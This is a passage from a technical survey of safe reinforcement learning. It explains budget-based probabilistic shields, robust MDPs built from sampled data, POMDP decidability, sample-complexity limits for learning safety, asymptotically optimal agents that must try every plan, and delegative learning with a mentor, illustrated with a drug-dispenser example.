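In an example from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* by Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), an agent twice chooses between a safe action and a risky one that has a 10% chance of causing a violation. It then faces a further, unavoidable 10% risk. Taking the risky action once makes the total risk 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and taking it twice makes it 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. If the threshold is 20%, a shield can allow the risky action at the second choice only if the agent took the safe action at the first.

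A shield that considers only the current state cannot do this. A common kind of shield blocks any action that multiplies the lowest achievable risk by more than a set factor. Here each risky action raises that risk from 10% to 19%, so a shield with a factor of two allows both. Heck and colleagues point out that such shields do not guarantee any level of safety.

The solution is to add a violation budget to the state, which is the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) developed a shield of this kind for known probabilities. The budget starts at p. With each action, the agent assigns a new budget to every possible next state, under two conditions:

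- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the states, is at most the current budget.
- Each state receives at least the lowest risk achievable from it. A violated state therefore receives 1.

Suppose the agent in the example starts with a budget of 20% and takes the first risky action. The violated state uses up 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the other state can receive at most (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 11.1%. A second risky action would need 19%, so the shield blocks it. If the agent had started with the safe action, its budget would still be 20% and the shield would allow the risky action next.

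With zero tolerance for violations (p = 0), one shield can make every policy safe and leave every already safe policy unchanged. But Heck and colleagues prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield does both. In their example, the environment sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that is certain to cause a violation. With a threshold of 50%, a safe policy may choose the harmful action on one side but not on both.

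However, the shield has information only about the side the agent reaches. If it allows the harmful action on both sides, it permits a policy with a risk of 100%. If it blocks the action on the left, it interferes with a safe policy that would have been harmless on the right.

One safe option is to assume the worst about the side the agent did not reach. In the experiments by Heck and colleagues, shields that did this allowed the same actions as zero tolerance. A less restrictive shield can allow the harmful action on the left only, as long as this choice is made beforehand and stays fixed during a run. If the shield chose a side after the agent moved, it would allow the harmful action on the left in some runs and on the right in others, and the total risk could again reach 100%.

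A budget avoids this problem because the agent has to commit to a plan before chance picks a side. The agent assigns the two sides budgets that average at most 50%, such as 100% on the left and 0% on the right. The shield can then enforce the budget for whichever side is picked. The impossibility proof does not apply, because it covers shields that receive only the history and the agent's current choice.

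### Robust Markov decision processes

Budget calculations require probabilities, which a hospital seldom knows exactly. For each state s and action a, a robust Markov decision process replaces the single distribution over next states with a set 𝒫(s, a), which contains every distribution the designer considers possible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the budget shield to such models.

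An imagined adversary picks one distribution from the set at each step and may base the choice on the whole history. The guarantee therefore also covers an environment whose probabilities change, for example because a patient becomes tolerant to the drug, as long as the probabilities stay within the sets.

Let β(s) be the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee from state s. It is 1 if s is a violated state. Otherwise,

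β(s) = min over actions a of [max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) β(s′)],

where the sum covers all next states s′. The smallest solution is the exact answer. A computer approaches it by applying the formula repeatedly, and can use any β for which the right side never exceeds the left, because such a β is an upper bound on the risk. If each set contains every distribution over the possible next states, the adversary can simply choose the next state. The recursion then reduces to the earlier game, with β equal to 0 in the winning region and 1 elsewhere.

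The maximum is easy to compute because the adversary can choose separately for each state and action. If the choices depend on one another, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known.

A shield can block actions that meet the safety threshold when the set of possible environments is wide. Suppose that in the example with two choices, each 10% risk is known only to lie between 5% and 15%. One risky action then has a worst-case total risk of 1 − 0.85², or about 27.8%. With a threshold of 20%, the shield blocks it even though the true total is 19%. The shield would allow it only if the upper limit on each risk were below about 10.6%.

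Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is sound and close to optimal:

- Soundness: if β is at most p at the start, every policy that keeps to the budget has a risk of at most p against every adversary. The shield also never leaves the agent without an allowed choice.
- Optimality: for every safe policy, some policy that keeps to the budget earns almost as much reward. The loss is at most 2Bε, where B is a bound on the size of the total reward, ε = Δ/(Δ + p − β(start)), and Δ is the largest error in β.

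If Δ is 0.001 and the starting risk is 0.049 below the threshold, ε is 0.02 and the loss is at most 4% of B. If the starting risk is only 0.001 below the threshold, the bound rises to B. When β is exact, the shield causes no loss of reward. The optimality theorem requires β(start) to be strictly below p. If the shield uses a simplified model of the state, the simplified history must also determine the full one.

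### From data to a guarantee

To estimate the sets, the designer samples each action in each state many times and counts the outcomes. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives a range for each transition that contains the true probability with confidence 1 − τ. With ψ transitions, the confidence that all the ranges are correct is at least 1 − ψτ. If all the ranges are correct, the true environment is one of the adversary's options, so the soundness theorem applies to it.

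This can require a lot of data. In the example with two choices, if 10% of the samples are violations, it takes roughly 12,000 samples to bring the upper limit below 10.6% with τ = 5%. A larger model needs a much smaller τ. One of the paper's test environments is a grid with 225 cells and five actions. If any cell could lead to any other, ψ would be 225² × 5 = 253,125, and an overall confidence of 95% would require a τ of about 0.0000002.

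Data alone also cannot prove that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has a probability of at least some known minimum.

They tested the shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pac-Man game, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action and an overall confidence of 95%. One grid rule depended on the history, since an agent that stepped on a bomb had to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for two steps in a row, with a tolerated risk of 1%. The automaton for this rule had 22 states, which gave 4,950 states when combined with those of the grid. In Pac-Man, the shield ignored the coins, which can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways, and tracked only the 4,624 combinations of position and direction for Pac-Man and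 the ghost.

The robust shields met their safety thresholds wherever the researchers could build them. Shields built as if the estimated probabilities were exact often missed them with small or moderate samples. In a version of Pac-Man where the agent sometimes slips, small samples made the sets so wide that no robust shield could meet the threshold. With more data, the reward approached the level achieved with a shield built from the true probabilities.

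These tests are too small to confirm the strictest thresholds. Each configuration was tested on 15 episodes, with results averaged over three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a violation would show with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 6.4%, so the main evidence for a 1% limit is the theorem. As in the third section, the chance of misleading data adds to the risk. In standard Pac-Man, it raises the bound on the overall chance of a violation from the tolerated 5% to 9.75%.

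The guarantee covers both training and later use, but only after data have been collected from earlier runs or a simulator. These experiments used a simulator to sample every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. A hospital could not collect data on double doses this way.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that collecting the data first leaves the agent unprotected during collection. Their agent instead learns behind a shield that updates its probability ranges as data arrive. They assume the designer knows which transitions are possible. Suppose an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the agent may never collect the data that would show it to be acceptable. An optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows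 the action, which may be unsafe.

*ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of future cost instead of a model. Its budget limits the expected cost, and when no choice fits the budget, the shield falls back on the action with the lowest estimated cost. The protection therefore depends on how accurate the estimate is.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

So far, the agent has known the current state of the model. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), several states can produce the same observation, and the agent must use the history to infer which state it is in.

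An agent whose sensor is delayed by d steps knows an old state and the d actions it has taken since. Cano Córdoba and colleagues compute shields for this case. In the worst case, the computation time grows like the number of states to the power d. Their method saves time by discarding states from which safety already can't be guaranteed under a shorter delay. For a simulated car approaching pedestrians, the computation took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three half-second steps.

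If the dispenser learns of each alarm one step late, it can still obey both rules when alarms are at least three steps apart, but it must give every dose as soon as it learns of the alarm. With a delay of two steps, it learns of the alarm after rule B's deadline, so it would have to guess, and no policy is surely safe.

For general POMDPs, the difficulty depends on how much risk the designer tolerates. To avoid all risk, the agent needs to know only which states are possible given the history, not how probable they are. The designer can therefore build a game in which each state is a set of possible hidden states, and remove the losing ones as before. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) gives such a procedure and derives the permitted actions from it. But n hidden states form up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, more than a million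 for n = 20.

Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that this growth is unavoidable in general. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means that an algorithm can solve it in exponential time and that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. A safe policy may also need exponentially large memory. Their results and the earlier ones they cite include the following:

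| Can some policy achieve this over an infinite run? | State visible | State partly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid bad states with probability 1 | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Avoid bad states with positive probability | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Avoid bad states with at least a given probability between 0 and 1 | polynomial time | undecidable |
| Avoid bad states from some point on, with probability 1 | polynomial time | undecidable |

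The second row requires more than knowing which states are possible. In an example from the paper, a system moves at random to one of two states that look alike. One is safe forever, while the other can lead to failure. In the game on sets, failure always remains possible and so eventually becomes certain, even though the real system has a positive chance of never failing. Chatterjee and colleagues solve this by looking for a state that the agent can reach safely with positive probability and from which it could avoid all risk.

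A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every case correctly, however long it runs. Madani, Hanks and Condon prove in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that questions such as whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold are undecidable when the run has no fixed end and the agent has only probabilistic information about the state. The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which read a string of symbols and move between states at random. No algorithm can always tell whether some string leads such a machine to accept with probability above a given threshold. If the symbols are actions and the agent learns nothing useful along the way, choosing a plan means choosing a string, so an algorithm for the planning problem would also solve the string problem.

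Approximating the best achievable probability is also undecidable, so no program can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy keeps the risk below 1% forever.

This result concerns the search for a policy. If a designer already has a policy with finite memory, a computer can combine it with the model and calculate its risk. A fixed time limit makes the search decidable because there are then only finitely many deterministic policies to compare, although their number grows quickly with the limit. With three observations, two actions and three steps, the agent must choose in 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 situations, which gives 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, deterministic policies.

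Limiting how long the agent can remain uncertain also helps. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies POMDPs in which the agent is certain to learn the exact state eventually. A ward might approximate this with regular full examinations of the patient. For two classes of such models, the paper gives exact algorithms that decide whether some policy satisfies a requirement with probability 1, including requirements like the one in the last row of the table. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) shows that, for models of this kind, an exponential-time algorithm can also approximate the best achievable probability.

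## Why safety cannot in general be learned by trial

The methods of the previous section require a description of every environment the agent might face. Without one, the agent would have to find out by trial which actions are dangerous, but some mistakes are permanent, so a single trial can ruin the whole run. Other dangers are so rare that no number of trials fixed in advance is enough to find them, even if the agent can start again after every mistake. Algorithms that guarantee success avoid these problems by assuming something about the environment or by accepting some damage.

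### An irreversible choice

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent cannot tell which is which. Trying an action therefore risks permanent low reward, while avoiding it may mean missing permanent high reward.

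To see how much this costs, let the high reward be 1 per step and the low reward 0, and consider two environments that differ only in which action leads where. The agent makes its choice before it has observed anything that distinguishes them, so it picks action 1 with the same probability x in both. Over a run of T steps, its expected regret is

- (1 − x)T in the environment where action 1 leads to the high reward, and
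- xT in the environment where action 2 does.

The two add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more, and regret therefore grows linearly with the length of the run. For any learner, the average loss per step stays at 1/2 or more in one of the environments, whereas a successful learner's should approach zero.

Delaying the decision doesn't help. Suppose the agent can also wait, which earns 1/2 per step and reveals nothing. An agent that waits forever loses 1/2 per step in both environments. An agent that waits for k steps and then chooses loses k/2 while waiting and (T − k)/2 afterwards, averaged over the two environments. In either case, the average loss over T steps is T/2.

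The low-reward state is a trap, a situation that the agent cannot leave and that permanently lowers what it can achieve. The third section's pair of environments, in which either a dose or a wait at step 1 causes a collapse, has the same structure.

Plaut and colleagues sort earlier work by how it avoids this problem. The most common approach is to assume that the agent can recover from every error, either because it restarts periodically or because it can get from any state to any other. With restarts, one trial is enough to solve Heaven or Hell. Other work tells the agent something in advance, such as which actions cause catastrophe, or lets it ask a mentor for help.

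Bowling and Elelimy measure regret only from the situations the agent actually reached, which is a less obvious way of assuming that it can recover from its mistakes. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that enters Hell counts as successful under this measure, because all actions are equally good there. They object that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterward.

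Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming an agent can always recover from its mistakes is more dangerous than most simplifications. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another, but one designed for an environment without traps may fail catastrophically where traps exist, because its design disregards that possibility.

### Dangers too rare to find

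Restarts remove the first obstacle but not the second. Yang and colleagues study what an agent can learn about a temporal-logic formula when it can return to its initial state at any time. They use a standard criterion from learning theory, "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N sampled transitions, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best achievable.

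A formula is learnable in this sense if a single algorithm succeeds in every finite MDP, with N bounded by a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The bound cannot depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them. As discussed in the second section, Yang and colleagues proved that the learnable formulas are exactly the finitary ones, those whose truth is always determined after a fixed number of steps.

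Their proof uses pairs of environments. For the requirement "never reach q", written G ¬q, the simplest pair has three states. The agent starts in g and stays permanently in h or q once it arrives there:

| Action in state g | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | moves to h with probability p, otherwise stays | moves to q with probability p, otherwise stays |
| a₂ | moves to q with probability p, otherwise stays | moves to h with probability p, otherwise stays |

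For example, g could be an illness that the dispenser must treat at every step with one of two drugs. Each dose of the first drug has a small chance p of curing the patient permanently, and each dose of the second has the same chance of causing a collapse. Always giving the first drug satisfies the requirement with probability 1, while always giving the second satisfies it with probability 0, because the repeated risk makes a collapse certain in an endless run.

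As long as the patient stays ill, the learner has the same data in both environments and can only guess. The probability that N samples contain at least one cure or collapse is at most

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For N = 1,000, this is about 63% if p = 0.001, but only about 0.1% if p = 0.000001. In the second case, 1,000 samples raise the chance of choosing the right drug from 50% to at most about 50.05% in at least one of the environments.

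The same reasoning shows how many samples a given level of confidence requires. With probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ the learner sees no change, and it then chooses wrongly at least half the time in one of the environments. Its failure probability there is at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2. To keep this below δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 5%, the learner needs about 2,300 samples for p = 0.001 and 2.3 million for p = 0.000001. The requirement grows without limit as p approaches zero. Since the learner doesn't know p, no number of samples chosen in advance is enough.

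This result holds even if the learner has a generative model, a simulator that can sample any action in any state. The simulator makes every collapse during training harmless, but in the drug example a million trials may still reveal nothing. This differs from Heaven or Hell, where one trial would reveal everything but the agent can't undo it. A perfect simulator that the learner can only sample therefore removes the danger of traps without making "never reach q" learnable in the PAC sense.

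### Why a time limit helps

A very small p matters only because the run has no end. Suppose the requirement is to avoid q for the first 1,000 steps, with a tolerance of 1%. If p is below about 0.00001, even the wrong drug causes a collapse in fewer than 1% of runs, so either choice is acceptable. If p is higher, about 300,000 samples have at least a 95% chance of containing a cure or collapse. So the learner can fix the number of samples without knowing p. Yang and colleagues reduce the problem for any finitary formula to maximizing reward over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms already exist.

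For formulas that are not finitary, the proof uses a loop that can repeat any number of times without determining whether the history satisfies the formula. Under Rule A, steps without a dose form such a loop. A history with no doses obeys the rule, but two doses in a row would still break it after any number of steps without one. The proof then builds a pair of environments in which one action can lead to the loop repeating forever and the other to two doses in a row, so choosing the right action is as hard as choosing the right drug.

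This is consistent with the earlier finding that a dispenser can obey rule A in any environment without learning anything, because "give" means different things in the two results. In the theorem, it describes the state of the environment, which the agent influences only through unknown probabilities. This would be the right model for a pump with a valve that sometimes sticks and releases an extra dose. In the earlier finding, "give" refers to the dispenser's own choice of action, so there is nothing to learn. The obstacle therefore affects requirements on what happens in the world, such as "no collapse ever occurs", much more than requirements on what the agent does.

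Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on an environment of this type, for five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. A designer who doesn't know p cannot tell from such experiments how long to train.

### Discounted objectives

Changing the objective can restore the guarantee. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) consider objectives that give every infinite history a numerical score. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two histories with the same first H steps have scores that differ by at most ε. They prove that every such objective is PAC-learnable from a finite number of samples. If a program can also compute the score to any desired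 accuracy, a computer can carry out the learning.

The proof cuts each history off after H steps, adds an arbitrary fixed continuation and uses the completed history's score as a reward at step H. An existing algorithm for finite runs then finds a good policy. The bound on the number of samples need not be polynomial here. The number can be enormous because the construction treats each history of up to H steps as a separate state.

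A yes-or-no verdict on an endless run is uniformly continuous only if it is finitary, because otherwise, however large H is, some violation after step H can change the score from 1 to 0. Discounting makes later violations change the score less. For example, a history could score 1 if it never breaks a rule and 1 − γⁿ if it first breaks the rule at step n. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, H is 459, since a first violation at that step or later lowers the score by less than 0.01.

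The drawback is that late violations hardly count, as with the discounted cost limits in the third section, but this also makes the objective learnable. Several published methods use discounted versions of temporal-logic formulas that come closer to the original as the discount factors approach 1. The 2023 paper proves that one of these is PAC-learnable at any fixed setting and says its proof strategy also applies to others. But no setting reaches the limit that corresponds to the original formula.

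### Assumptions about the environment

A designer who wants to keep the original objective must know something about the transition probabilities. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) shows that knowing how quickly a run settles into its long-term behavior is enough. In a finite MDP, a memoryless policy eventually leads the agent into a group of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent has visited every state in such a group twice within T steps. The MDP's ε-recurrence time is the largest of these times over all deterministic memoryless policies.

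Given T, the algorithm repeatedly runs T steps from the start and estimates the transition probabilities. It treats every action it has not sampled often enough as if it guaranteed success, so the agent seeks out those actions. Training stops when the current policy can reach only well-sampled parts of the environment within T steps. This takes at most a polynomial number of steps, on the order of |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴ ignoring logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

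This does not avoid the problem of rare dangers, because T depends on them. In the drug example with p = 0.000001 and ε = 5%, T is about three million. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound on T for designers who know only the smallest positive transition probability, but the bound can be very high. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 5%, it is about 740 billion steps.

Even small problems can require a lot of data. In one experiment, an agent had to visit two cells of a small grid repeatedly while avoiding a trap. The problem had 12 combined states, four actions and a recurrence time of only 19. With the paper's settings of ε = 5% and δ = 10%, the formula requires about 71 million samples of an action in a state before its probabilities count as known. The algorithm took about 40 minutes. It guarantees only that the chance of success is within 6ε, or 30 percentage points,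 of the best achievable, although Perez and colleagues never observed a run end with a suboptimal policy.

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, find more exactly what a learner needs to know when it can sample any action in any state. Let B be an upper bound on the transient time, the expected number of steps before a run reaches the states it will keep revisiting. Up to logarithmic factors, on the order of B/ε² samples of each action in each state are enough to learn to avoid a permanent unsafe state, and no algorithm can do substantially better in general. Satisfying a safety property that a finite automaton can check amounts to avoiding such a state, because the automaton never leaves its "violated" state.

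Learning to satisfy a requirement to visit certain states infinitely often takes a further 1/p samples, where p is a lower bound on certain positive transition probabilities. In the paper's example, every policy reaches its long-term behavior within two steps, but the best action depends on whether one transition is impossible or merely very rare. The learner cannot tell which without enough samples to observe the rare transition.

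Wagner, Witzman and Ong also describe what to do when B and p are unknown. The learner reruns the algorithm, each time with more data, a larger guess for B and a smaller ε. With probability 1, its policies become optimal in the limit, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given time. With N samples per action and state, the paper's schedule uses N^(1/4) as its guess for B. In the drug example with p = 0.000001, the true transient time is a million steps, and the guess doesn't reach a million until N = 10²⁴.

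*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) also notes that PAC guarantees depend on quantities that are typically unknown. For the task of reaching a target state, it instead aims for performance that becomes optimal in the limit (asymptotic optimality).

### Agents that must try everything

Asymptotic optimality does no harm to an agent that trains in a simulator. For an agent that learns in a dangerous world without restarts, Cohen and colleagues prove that it can be fatal. They consider the class of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate to any accuracy. In their definition, a policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in this class,

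V\*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

Here hₜ is the history up to step t, V^π is the value of following π from then on, and V\* is the highest value any policy could achieve from then on. Because both values start from the history that occurred, falling into a trap lowers V\* as well as V^π. An agent that has made the wrong choice in Heaven or Hell is optimal from the next step on, since no policy could do better from there. The definition is therefore a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret, which compares the agent with what was possible from the beginning.

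By the theorem, if such an agent acts in an environment that satisfies a certain assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event remains accessible exactly when some kind of situation that a program can recognize keeps recurring, and some computable plan of k steps, started in any such situation, causes the event with at least a fixed positive probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will be destroyed unless it loses the ability to cause its own destruction.

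The "no heaven" assumption is that the agent's value does not come arbitrarily close to the maximum again and again. It rules out near-maximal reward forever but allows maximal reward at infinitely many separate steps. Without it, an agent with near-perfect reward could stop exploring because it would have nothing to gain.

The main step of the proof shows that the agent must try every computable plan infinitely often in every recurring situation:

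1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only n times and then never again, although the situation keeps recurring.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the plan has had n + 1 trials, and then gives maximal reward forever.
3. The agent observes the same history in both environments, so it never makes the next trial in the second one either.
4. In the second environment, it therefore keeps passing up the chance of perfect reward, while its own value stays below the maximum. It is not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the premise.

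The full argument covers plans of several steps by induction on their length. If such a plan has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving m separate trials is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which approaches zero as m grows.

A dispenser with this property would sometimes give a healthy patient ten doses in a row. No matter how often this had gone badly, there would be a computable environment in which the next attempt produced perfect health forever. The problem therefore comes from requiring the dispenser to succeed in every computable environment. The theorem does not apply if the designer can rule out environments like the one above in advance, but that requires knowing enough about the world.

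The theorem also gives no time limit, so it does not show that an agent is likely to be destroyed in any particular run. An event can also become inaccessible for harmless reasons. Cohen and colleagues call an advanced agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer reach a destructive state, because in the real world this would usually mean a large loss of ability. They concede that the word does not fit a chess program, which never had the ability. It also seems too strong for an agent protected by a good shield, which makes a disaster inaccessible by removing a few actions.

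The result still applies to existing agent designs. Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, that earlier work had proved asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. All three keep trying everything, even in environments that violate the "no heaven" assumption. Two of them satisfy only a weaker definition of asymptotic optimality, in which the average gap between V\* and V^π approaches zero. For such agents, an event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

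### When it is rational to stop exploring

An agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior over environments may stop exploring, in which case it isn't asymptotically optimal. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to this step never coming, and its discount factor is 0.9.

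At the start, trying action 1 once is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and receives a reward of 0, the probability that action 1 will never give a reward is then at least 102/103. One more try has an expected value of at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for staying with action 0. The agent should therefore never try action 1 again, even though it may be missing a better reward for the rest of the run. Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of behavior reasonable in a dangerous environment.

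### Learning from a finite number of violations

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, reach a more hopeful conclusion for a learner that can survive its mistakes. They separate the search for safe actions from the search for the best one. Finding the unsafe actions can take much less data than finding the best action, because one instance of damage proves an action is not perfectly safe, whereas comparing two actions' rewards requires estimating both.

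In the simplest setting, the learner has K actions, of which M sometimes cause damage, and the probabilities never change. It picks at random from the remaining actions and permanently discards any action that causes damage. It never discards a safe action, and each unsafe action causes damage exactly once. If every unsafe action has a damage probability of at least μ, the expected number of trials until all of them are gone is at most

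(M + (K − M) · log(M + 1)) / μ,

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose engineers test ten settings of a pump, three of which break a valve in at least 1% of uses. The expected number of trials is then at most about 1,270, and the search costs three valves.

This is consistent with the result on rare dangers, because the number of trials depends on μ. If the engineers don't know μ, the expected time is still finite, but they can't tell when the search is over. A setting that breaks a valve once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of breaking none in 1,000 trials. The method also avoids the destruction theorem, because it never retries an action that has caused damage. It would miss an environment in which the second attempt leads to lasting reward, but the assumption of fixed damage probabilities excludes such environments.

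In an MDP, an action can be unsafe because of what happens later. Castellano and colleagues keep a table that marks an action in a state as unsafe if it has caused damage or has led to a state in which every action is already marked. This is the same backward reasoning as in the previous section's game, but it uses samples instead of a model. The expected number of samples until the table is complete is at most

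(L + 1) · |S||A| · log(|S||A| + 1) / ρ,

where L is the longest delay before an unsafe action can reveal itself and ρ is a lower bound on all positive transition probabilities. With ten states, two actions, L = 2 and ρ = 0.01, this is about 18,000 samples. Since the learner never repeats an action in a state where it has caused damage, there can be at most 20 instances of damage.

The learner must be able to sample any unmarked action in any state. In the paper's navigation experiment, the learner used restarts instead. A simulated robot moved through a square room with an obstacle, and each episode began at a random position and ended after 100 steps or a collision. After two million episodes, the robot had a table of unsafe actions. A second learner that used this table to find a route to a goal succeeded in all 100 test runs at every stage of its training. One without the table succeeded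 in about half of them after both 20,000 and 50,000 episodes. The comparison does not count the collisions the robot had while building the table.

If some damage is acceptable, the learner can keep an action until the evidence shows that its damage probability is above a limit. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the learner must have at most a 5% chance of wrongly discarding an action whose true damage probability is 5% or less. The paper's bound then gives about 146 expected trials to identify each unsafe action. This causes more damage than the strict version because unsafe actions stay in use longer.

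### Who can afford the damage

A finite number of violations is acceptable only if each one is limited in size and leaves the learner able to continue. Violations meet both conditions in a simulator or on a test bench with replaceable parts, and they can meet them when software runs in an isolated copy of a system that the operator can restore. A first dose that kills a patient does not meet them, nor does any other catastrophe in Christiano's sense. Testing in a simulator also reveals only the dangers included in it, so a dispenser that trains on simulated patients learns nothing about an allergy the simulator omits.

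When no violation is acceptable, the designer needs to know more at the start. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, study machines whose state x changes continuously according to

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where u is the control signal, f is unknown and g is partly known. The designer of a bicycle controller, for instance, may know that steering left turns the bicycle left but not how sharply. The designer also knows which states are safe.

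Ray and colleagues prove that no controller can guarantee safety from a single observation of the state, even if it knows g exactly, because at the edge of the safe region the unknown drift f could carry the machine out. But a record of the recent past, however short, is enough. From it, the controller can tell how the machine is moving under the last control signal, and change that signal to push the machine back. This works only if the control can push the state in every direction with enough force.

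The controller needs no trial and error because the designer has marked the edge of the safe region, and the machine must reach that edge before it can leave. When a drug causes a collapse several steps after the dose, there is no such warning unless the designer knows which earlier signs to include in the state.

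## Learning to be safe by asking a mentor

A designer who cannot list the unsafe states may still have access to a mentor who acts safely in them. The agent can ask this mentor for information that trial and error would reveal too late. In the previous section's problem, where one action leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, one question is enough because the agent sees the mentor take the right action. The difficulty is deciding when to ask, since an agent that asks at every step saves the mentor no work.

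### The protocol

Every step has the same form:

1. The agent observes the current state.
2. It decides whether to ask.
3. If it asks, the mentor chooses the action and the agent sees the choice. If not, the agent chooses.

The dispenser's mentor could be a nurse who answers either "give" or "wait". The nurse doesn't explain the answer or say whether the other action would have done harm. Christiano's catastrophe oracle provides more information but, unlike the mentor, isn't available while the agent acts.

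The agent aims to keep both its regret and its number of questions growing more slowly than the length of the run, T, so that the loss per step and the rate of questions approach zero. Without asking, it has no safe way to tell the two actions apart. If it asks at every step, it does exactly as well as the mentor but never becomes independent. If the number of questions grows like √T, the agent asks at 1% of steps in a run of 10,000 and at 0.1% in a run of a million.

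### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent can meet both goals in a world with traps and without restarts. The agent has a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes a finite MDP and the policy that the mentor follows in it. The hypotheses agree on the states, actions and rewards but can differ on the transition probabilities and the mentor's policy. Under every hypothesis, the mentor must meet two conditions:

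- It never takes an action that lowers the reward achievable in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
- In every state, it takes some long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε.

By the first condition, any action that the mentor might take in a state is safe there. The agent uses this as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, it draws a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities and adopts an optimal policy for it.
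2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates the step to the mentor.
3. It updates the probabilities after each step, using the new state and any action by the mentor, and discards every hypothesis whose probability is below a threshold η.

Suppose a patient needs one of two drugs. The right drug comforts the patient for one time step, which earns a reward of 1, while the wrong drug does permanent harm. Waiting earns no reward but has no lasting effect. The agent has two hypotheses about which drug is right. The mentor, a nurse, knows the answer but is overcautious, giving the right drug 20% of the time and otherwise waiting.

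For each drug, there is a hypothesis under which the nurse would never give it, so the agent delegates instead of giving either one. If the nurse waits, the agent learns nothing, because waiting is equally likely under both hypotheses. The agent learns which hypothesis is true when the nurse first gives a drug, which takes five delegations on average. From the next interval at the latest, the agent gives the right drug at every step and earns five times as much reward as the nurse.

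The agent has to outperform some mentors because Kosoy measures regret against the best policy. If every action is safe, even a mentor who acts at random can meet both conditions, and an agent that always delegated to that mentor would do no better than chance.

The number of delegations is limited because each one provides information. When the agent delegates an action, the hypothesis it drew implies that the mentor takes this action with probability above ε, while another hypothesis, which has probability at least η, implies that the mentor never takes it. Watching the mentor therefore reduces the agent's uncertainty on average by an amount on the order of ηε. The initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is on the order of ln N/(ηε).

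Discarding unlikely hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. Otherwise, it could have to delegate because of a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion. But the agent has a chance of up to η(N − 1) of discarding the true hypothesis, after which it may enter a trap.

With suitable settings and γ close enough to 1, regret under every hypothesis is at most

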